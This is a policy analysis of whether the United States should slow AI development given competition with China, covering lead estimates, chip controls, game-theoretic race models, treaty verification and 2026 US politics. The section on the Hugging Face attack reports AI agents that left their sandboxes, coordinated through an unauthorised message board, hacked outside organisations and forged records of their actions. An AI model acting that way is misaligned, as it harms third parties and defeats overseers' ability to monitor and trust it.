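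A release delay gives testers and defenders time, but it makes the public less safe than a limit on compute would because it doesn't restrict internal use. It protects the lead better than other slowdowns but does the least to prevent loss of control. Amodei's waiting period would restrict internal research, so it would probably reduce the lead somewhat.

Better defences against copying would change this calculation. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would hold China back less. Supporters of pacing therefore cannot count the full benefit of stopping distillation and also assume that China would slow down for lack of models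 to copy.

### Chips, theft and Beijing's own choices

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Much of the difference between 50 and 16 comes from American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. With a ratio of 50, the formula gives a lead from compute of about 18 months, instead of the 13 months it gives with 16. The comparison is rough because a year's production is not the same as the stock of chips in use, but it suggests that closing those channels could add more to the American lead than halving American compute would subtract.

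Renting is the largest channel. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with the result. Smuggling is harder to measure, but one network alone moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Enforcement can work. Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips.

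China's own chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei is also short of fast memory, and only about 16 per cent of its AI chips this year use memory made in China. These shortages matter most for a delay of a year or two, since it is hard to predict what China will be able to make over a ten-year pause.

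Stolen weights would change the estimate more suddenly. A spy who copies an unreleased American model gives China that model's abilities at once, however much compute it took to train. China would still need chips to run the model widely, and more chips to improve on it. A slowdown would help if companies used the time to secure their weights, but a pause that left a finished model on poorly protected servers would make the theft more valuable.

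Beijing might also slow its own companies for reasons that have nothing to do with the United States. A founder of Z.ai had promised a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses whether Xi Jinping would license such a model, lock it down or allow it freely. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* considers possibilities ranging from free release to nationalisation. Xi committed himself to open source in a July speech, but a model that could break into Chinese banks would test that commitment. The next section discusses whether the two governments could agree to hold back together.

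### Whether a lead would last

The idea of a lasting advantage goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in AI large enough to let its owner dominate everyone else. Anthropic is more cautious and says there is no finish line, but it expects advantages to compound because a company with more compute finds better methods sooner and its models help build their successors. It also believes that a government could put some new AI abilities into military use within weeks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had a defence.

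The Cipher Brief, which covers intelligence and defence, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It calls a lead of three to seven months "effectively meaningless" to armed forces because they take years to absorb new technology. Both claims can be true, but of different weapons. An intelligence service can use a better hacking model as soon as it has one, whereas a navy has to buy equipment and retrain people. The case for urgency is therefore much stronger in hacking than in most kinds of warfare.

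So far, American companies have reached each new level of capability first, and Chinese companies have followed within months. If leads erode that easily, China could not expect to keep one for long either. Anyone who believes that a seven-month American lead is fragile but a seven-month Chinese lead would be permanent needs to explain the difference. The usual explanation is recursive self-improvement. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim of a permanent Chinese lead depend on the same runaway process that most supporters of a slowdown want to prevent.

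Belief in a decisive advantage is also dangerous if both governments hold it. The Cairo Review points out that a country which thought its rival was about to win might attack the rival's data centres, or that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. A large American lead could make either move more likely, rather than help negotiations as Anthropic hopes.

### Whether falling behind is worse than going fast

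A lead in AI is only worth having if the leader can control what it builds. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the view that racing towards uncontrollable AI is "competing to be the one with the privilege of killing everyone". On that view, it hardly matters which country builds such AI first.

The best reply is that slowing down America might not reduce the danger, because a less careful China would take the lead. Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by last year, and CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But these results are mostly about misuse, and a model that refuses to help a criminal may still escape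 its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

The choice can be written as a comparison. Slowing down is worthwhile if

(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × (harm of a catastrophe) > (rise in the chance of a Chinese lead) × (harm of a Chinese lead)

Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 8 per cent and raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 5 to 15 per cent. It would be worthwhile if the catastrophe were more than five times as bad as Chinese leadership. Most people would say that human extinction is more than five times as bad. But if faster Chinese development cancelled out the fall in risk, a slowdown would not be worthwhile, however bad the catastrophe. The two sides are therefore arguing largely about how much the extra time would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

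Anthropic's position also contains a reason to slow down. Anthropic warns that in a close race, companies will skip safety tests and governments will delay rules for fear of falling behind. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down somewhat and still be ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei therefore wants mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models, although he believes democracies must stay ahead.

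Many AI safety rules would take only a few employees' time, so the China argument has little force against them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looked at the main American proposals of 2025, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether models can help with weapons, and called them "relatively cheap asks".

### A short delay, a year's pause and a permanent ban

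A longer halt strengthens the China argument. If American companies stop completely when China is seven months behind, and China keeps its usual pace, the American lead after *m* months is 7 − *m* months. If China instead loses everything it gains from new American models, the Institute for Progress estimate suggests that it would need about 13 months to reach today's American level, so the lead would be 13 − *m* months, capped at seven.

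| Complete American halt | If China keeps its usual pace | If China has no new American models to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | United States 4 months ahead | United States 7 months ahead |
| 12 months | China 5 months ahead | United States 1 month ahead |
| 36 months | China 29 months ahead | China 23 months ahead |

The last row is the least reliable because it depends on China advancing as fast in the lead as it does while catching up. The table also includes no American progress during a pause, although most proposals would allow some research. American companies would still have far more chips when they resumed development.

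The United States stays ahead in both cases if the delay is three months. Opposing such a delay on these grounds requires believing that a few months of lead are enormously valuable, so the objection depends almost entirely on the claim of a lasting advantage. Anthropic evidently didn't think six weeks would be decisive when it delayed its own training run.

The effect of a one-year pause depends mainly on whether China would slow down too. If China kept its usual pace, it would take the lead, and even in the favourable case the United States would keep almost none of its lead. ChinaTalk's case for slowing down unilaterally therefore supports moderate limits and delays, but not a full one-year halt. Opponents of the pause still have to show that the United States could not use its extra compute to regain the lead afterwards, so their argument again depends on the claim of a lasting advantage.

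Under an indefinite American ban, it makes little difference whether China is four months behind or 14. If China wants superintelligence and keeps working, it will eventually pass a country that has stopped. The argument then depends on the claims that China wants superintelligence, that it would refuse to stop, and that Chinese superintelligence would be worse than an American one. People who think nobody can control superintelligence reject the last claim, but by their own reasoning a Chinese system would be just as deadly to Americans, so an American ban alone should not satisfy them.

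## Whether the United States and China could slow down together

If a long American pause works only when China stops too, the obvious remedy is an agreement between the two countries. The usual objection is that either government would cheat as soon as the other held back. Whether a government would cheat depends partly on what it could gain and partly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

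In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. The name comes from a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

The same race can be either game, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose joint restraint is worth 60 to each country. Winning alone is worth 100, an even race 50 and being left behind 0. A catastrophe is worth −200 to both countries, and it happens with probability *r* if either of them races. A country that races while its rival holds back can then expect

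100(1 − *r*) − 200*r* = 100 − 300*r*

That beats the 60 from joint restraint only if *r* is below about 13 per cent.

| What a country does (illustrative payoffs) | If *r* is 5% | If *r* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 60 | 60 |
| Races while its rival holds back | 85 | 40 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 37.5 | 0 |
| Holds back while its rival races | −10 | −40 |

At 5 per cent the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. At 20 per cent, cheating a restrained rival brings 40 instead of 60, so neither country wants to cheat. But each still does better by racing if the other races, so two governments that would both rather stop may keep going because they don't trust each other.

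Which game the governments are playing therefore depends on their beliefs about risk. A president who dismisses the danger as a hoax, as Trump has, will see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise from Beijing is worth very little. Strong evidence of danger could do more for an agreement than skilful diplomacy, but it would have to convince both governments, because a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent still gains by cheating, and its rival knows this.

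Even if both governments are frightened, each needs some confidence that the other will hold back. If *r* is 20 per cent and the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 60*p* − 40(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 40*p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If *r* is 30 per cent, a 41 per cent chance that the rival will hold back is enough.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played a similar game, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but built up risk, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as on their appetite for risk. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment is a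 poor guide to how people would act if one side's recklessness could kill both.

### Why a close race is dangerous

Countries that race can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams share a level of enmity *e*, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

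When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each settles on a safety level of μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), capped at 1. The table applies the model's formulas with μ set to 1. The percentages show how the risk changes with each factor and are not forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everybody knows every team's capability |
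|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of rivals' capabilities. When teams can compare capabilities, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is little if the lead is narrow. Public benchmarks that show Chinese models a few months behind American ones may therefore make both sides less careful. An agreement needs information about compliance, and inspectors would ideally collect it without revealing how good either side's models are.

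The main objection to this model is that no team can choose to stop building. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds that choice for two states and allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If both governments consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they consider it somewhat less bad, they face a stag hunt, in which each is better off pausing only if the other does too, and when they are nearly level they tend to race. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, which suggests that AI companies' confident predictions make diplomacy harder.

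Roussel and colleagues also find conditions in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to overtake. Opponents of an American pause fear this outcome. No journal has yet reviewed the paper, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

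Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence and argue that these are reasons not to race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care above all about survival. If both are true, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a handful of people would hold enough power to end American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

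Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer joint restraint, which makes the race a stag hunt. They give joint restraint a payoff of 10, a mutual race 1, racing while the rival holds back 2, and holding back while the rival races 0. With those numbers, a government should hold back if it sees at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. But the threshold is this low because they value joint restraint five times as highly as racing while the rival holds back. In the earlier example, with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the threshold was 67 per cent.

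The case for a joint slowdown is weakest in its assumption that both governments see the danger. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. A government that cared only about national survival would then build it. An agreement has to lower the chance that China builds one, and a government that doubted the risk of losing control would have less reason to seek an agreement.

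### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, do not expect a voluntary moratorium to work, since armed forces want abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and neither side could check on the other. Instead, they would have each power threaten to sabotage any AI project through which a rival tried to dominate it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A government could start by spying on a project and secretly corrupting its training runs. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles.

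Threats of this kind could work even on leaders who don't believe in catastrophe. In the illustrative game with *r* at 5 per cent, racing alone is worth 85. If the rival had a 30 per cent chance of wrecking the project and leaving the racer with nothing, that would fall to 59.5, slightly less than the value of joint restraint.

The greatest objection is that sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers learned to protect their projects from hacking, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Each government would also have to judge which of its rival's data centres were training a dangerous model and which were answering customers' questions. A mistake would be especially risky during a crisis over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers such a crisis more likely to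 turn into war if the two countries are racing.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on which kinds of attack are more serious, and to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Their plan therefore needs much of the same verification as a treaty, but it has the advantage that governments don't have to trust each other to keep a signed agreement.

### How Beijing describes a slowdown

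The Chinese government says it wants to cooperate on AI risks, but it did not propose a pause in its statements around the autumn summits. On 14 September, when journalists asked about the American debate, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for open and inclusive development and criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". At their meeting in November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to China's state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

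Commentators in the state press are blunter. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes three experts who see the American argument over a moratorium as a dispute about how to contain China. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecommunications industry, said American companies had grown nervous about Chinese competition: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings an excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not brought them an overwhelming lead.

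None of the three is an AI safety researcher, and a party newspaper chooses whom to quote. Some leading Chinese scientists are more worried. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing to call for red lines, including one against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval.

China still has reasonable grounds to suspect containment. Amodei would combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls to keep democracies ahead, and a joint freeze on those terms would keep China in second place. In the illustrative game, if such a freeze were worth only 40 to China, China would gain by cheating if it put the risk of catastrophe below 20 per cent, while the United States would gain only if it put the risk below 13 per cent. Washington could make the freeze more attractive to China by relaxing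 chip controls, but that would give up the advantage that makes many Americans willing to consider slowing down.

### From the September summit to Shenzhen

When they met in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi did agree to more modest steps, including a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry's statement still called it AI.

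An incident channel could be useful after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Washington would need to tell Beijing quickly that it had not attacked. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November and expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working.

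The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is one official's account of a conversation, and "major" is vague. The reported agreement extends an understanding from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

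None of these agreements limits how either country trains its models. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that in Shenzhen Trump called AI almost entirely positive and rejected "globalist" regulation. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. In the same week, his administration made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him freer to hold talks, but that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

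The two governments began with measures that require little trust. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that whatever its rival does, a government gains from keeping people in charge of its weapons, because a weapon that escalates by itself endangers its owner first. The same is true of a crisis line. But a pause requires each government to give up an advantage today without knowing whether the other has done so. Amir may be too optimistic about weapons, since an army that could win by reacting faster than people can would be tempted to let its weapons act without human control.

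### What inspectors could check

Amir also writes that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. That is true of software, but a frontier training run needs thousands of chips in a building with a large electricity supply. An agreement could rely on these physical requirements, at least for the largest projects.

| What an agreement might limit | How the other side could check | Main weakness |
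|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Count the output of a few factories and register each chip's owner | Stocks that a country has already hidden or smuggled |
| Large data centres | Satellite pictures, heat and power use | Size says little about what the chips are doing |
| Long training runs | Weeks of steady power use, company records, visits | Other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, can look similar |
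| Small or scattered runs | Meters built into chips | Nobody has a working meter that is secure enough |
| Better algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | The work needs little equipment and may leave no visible trace |
| Use of finished models | Logs kept by whoever runs them | A government that wants to cheat can falsify its own logs |

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing chips and found that the ones most useful for a treaty are the least mature. The best example is a meter that counts a chip's operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's built-in software can access them. A secure version would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, secure meters would become common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. That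 is a long wait if AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves.

The meters would need to show evidence of tampering, but they would not have to make it impossible. Ansari proposes this standard, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies to its seals and cameras in nuclear plants. An inspector who finds a broken seal doesn't know what the country did, but the other side has a reason to ask questions.

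Checking how a government uses a finished model is less promising. A second study by Ansari, *Beyond Training* (2026), rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models while they run. Companies already have the basic technology for 15 of them, but none was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. The lack of adequate checks matters more as models' reasoning improves. In one of Ansari's examples, an ability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model did much more computation for each answer.

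Inspections good enough to prove compliance can also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected country. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that this happens often enough to make arms-control agreements rare. The problem is worst when a technology is in use everywhere and its civilian and military uses look alike. General-purpose AI fits that description, but Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary AI and to have no role in the economy until it succeeds. The second expectation is doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence train one general model and then sell it, use it for research and supply it to the government. Inspectors in their data centres would see all three kinds of work.

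### A draft treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with current methods, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could train models using 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and people could keep using existing AI. The cap is a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold and about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3.

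Members would also have to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. This threshold is tiny compared with a data centre of 100,000 chips because the cap is so low. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A cheat with 320 chips could do it in three months using less than half a megawatt, and satellites would not detect it. If the cap were 10²⁶, the cheat would need 32,000 chips and about 45 megawatts to finish in the same time, which would be far harder to hide.

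A low cap therefore prevents more of the dangerous models but is harder to enforce, because inspectors have to account for the chips themselves, not just find the buildings that house them. The smuggling network that handled at least $160 million worth of chips shows how hard that could be. That sum would buy over 5,000 H100s at roughly $30,000 each, enough to reach MIRI's cap in less than a week. Al Ramiah and colleagues, drawing on earlier MIRI research, propose chips with built-in limits, which would help in future but would not affect chips already in China.

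MIRI would also forbid research that makes AI training more efficient. Otherwise, if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP when the agreement starts will fit under the cap about two years later. But the research ban would be the hardest part of the draft to verify. Governments would have to interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and decide which ideas were too dangerous to study, in a field that produces thousands of papers a year. MIRI accepts that the political will for its agreement doesn't yet exist.

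### What the test ban and the germ-weapons treaty achieved

In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, without inspections, while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it must have prepared during the pause. AI developers could likewise spend a pause designing their next training runs.

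The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 lasted because it covered only what other countries could detect from outside. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which fallout or sensors would reveal. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviets would accept no more than three. The negotiators left underground tests out and then finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

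The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not end the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, all of them underground. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year. An AI agreement that banned only very large training runs would probably have a similar effect. It could prevent the most dangerous runs for a while, but developers would put more effort into algorithms and reasoning, where nobody could watch them.

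The more ambitious Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992.

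The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and didn't secretly rebuild them. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later said he and his colleagues were sure the Americans were cheating too. In a stag hunt, that belief is enough to make a country cheat. This is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that states that recognised each other as rational might need little verification.

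Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose its biological defence work and drug companies' trade secrets. American AI companies already have similar worries about outside evaluators at home, and they would object much more strongly to inspectors who reported to Beijing.

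## The dispute over slowing AI in the second half of 2026

An agreement with China was very unlikely in the autumn of 2026, partly because the US government did not want to slow AI development at all. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said in September that it should go more slowly. The president, the Speaker of the House and the Treasury secretary disagreed, and all three brought up China.

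### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began communicating through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* takes these figures from a review that two research groups, Redwood Research and METR, published on 26 August. The reviewers also found agents looking for ways to hide or falsify records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained a successful forgery, though the reviewers described the forgery as small-scale.

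OpenAI did not notice the attack for about a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The delay did as much political damage as the attack because it undermined the claim that companies can supervise their own systems. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations, which made it hard to blame the problem on one careless company.

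Before July, people who warned about loss of control relied mostly on experiments and hypothetical cases. After the attack on Hugging Face, they could cite a real victim. But few voters had heard of the company, and the attack caused no catastrophe. It alarmed the public less than it alarmed legislators who already followed AI.

In early September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that his warning had jolted some members of Congress. Her sources thought only one AI safety bill had a chance before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, were still writing it with the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

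### How Washington answered the executives

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him. Speaker Mike Johnson replied on CNN the next day. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). He wanted executives and policymakers to meet, perhaps at the White House, and work out a balance. In the same interview, he said Congress was "obviously less qualified" to know the details of AI than the people building it, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*.

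None of the three executives had asked for a moratorium. Amodei wanted to slow down only as far as the American lead allowed, which by most estimates means a delay of a few months. Johnson's objection is reasonable against a long American pause, like the one Sanders and Casar had announced that month, but he mostly did not address the executives' milder request.

Reporters asked Trump about it the same Sunday at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that the government already had enough legal authority over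 AI companies and that restrictions could benefit China.

Trump repeated the argument at the United Nations on 22 September, where he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying that America was leading China "by a lot". If that is true, it weakens his case against a short delay.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the most extreme version of the argument early in the month, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). When he testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September, he accused the labs of offering to slow down in return for "a waiver on liability" and said the best guarantee of safety was to hold developers responsible for what they build (FedScoop's *Treasury’s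 Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. This appears to mean relief from antitrust law, which would not stop anyone from suing over harm. Bessent's suspicion still had some basis, because OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm done by AI. Bessent's remedy works better for ordinary accidents than for the disasters the executives were warning about, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to sue.

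In an October interview with Axios, Bessent called the warnings exaggerated and unhelpful and said the Chinese must not be allowed to overtake America. He added that executives who wanted a slower pace should slow down themselves, according to El Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي*. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their own work that autumn. But a company that slows down alone loses business to competitors that don't, which is why Amodei wanted a law.

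### Ten House members and an early recess

Some members of Congress disagreed with Johnson. Solender (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he received a letter on 11 September urging him to cancel the coming House recess because of the AI warnings. A second letter, dated 15 September, came from seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act.

The ten members called the recent incidents "warning shots" and asked House leaders to move bills on "AI oversight, security, and transparency", according to a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). They did not ask for a slowdown. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* names several of the bills they wanted, including one that would make developers publish information about their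 training data and the CREATE AI Act, which would give more researchers access to computing power. Passing all of these bills would have done little to slow frontier training.

Johnson cancelled votes that Thursday, so the recess began a day early and ran until after the midterms. Members facing an election wanted to go home and campaign, and they left despite an urgent letter about AI. The China argument played no obvious part in Johnson's decision.

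The Sanders–Casar bill came out a week later and had even less chance. AP gave it "long odds" in the Los Angeles Times, because the Republican Congress had struggled to agree on much milder rules. AP also wrote that one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions was that America would slow down while China carried on. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, so Trump could negotiate with Xi.

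Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Others who worry about superintelligence did not endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill is unlikely to attract many Republicans if it can't get the support of all the safety groups.

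### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September Trump met with executives, much as Johnson had suggested. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed an accord with him. AP reports that the accord left room for later regulation but consisted mostly of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. The external audits are supposed to check whether AI systems operate as intended, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026).

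The accord is not legally binding, so a company could lawfully ignore its auditor's findings or stop hiring auditors. Even a company that kept its word might not slow down, because an audit delays a model only if somebody acts on the result. Trump told reporters that the approach relied heavily on self-regulation, with the Justice Department and the FBI there to enforce existing law. On the same day, he signed an order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

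The accord gave Amodei a weak version of his first step, which was outside evaluation, but not the common limits on progress that he wanted next. It helped Trump more, because he could now say that the industry had agreed to safety measures. The signatures of the three executives who had asked for a slowdown made that claim more convincing.

In an AP-NORC survey that finished the day before the signing, 67 per cent of respondents disapproved of how Trump was handling AI and 31 per cent approved.

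### Which arguments each side used

The table sorts the main speakers by the arguments they made in public between August and early December.

| Speaker | Position | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Against slowing | China; self-regulation; the danger is a "hoax" |
| Mike Johnson | Against a moratorium, for talks with companies | China; self-regulation |
| Scott Bessent | Against slowing | China; economic growth; self-regulation; distrust of large labs |
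| David Sacks | Against federal testing before release | China; distrust of Anthropic |
| Brivael Le Pogam, start-up founder | Against a legal speed limit | Distrust of large labs and of regulators |
| Dario Amodei | For slowing, by law | Safety, while staying ahead of China |
| Sam Altman and Elon Musk | For slowing | Safety |
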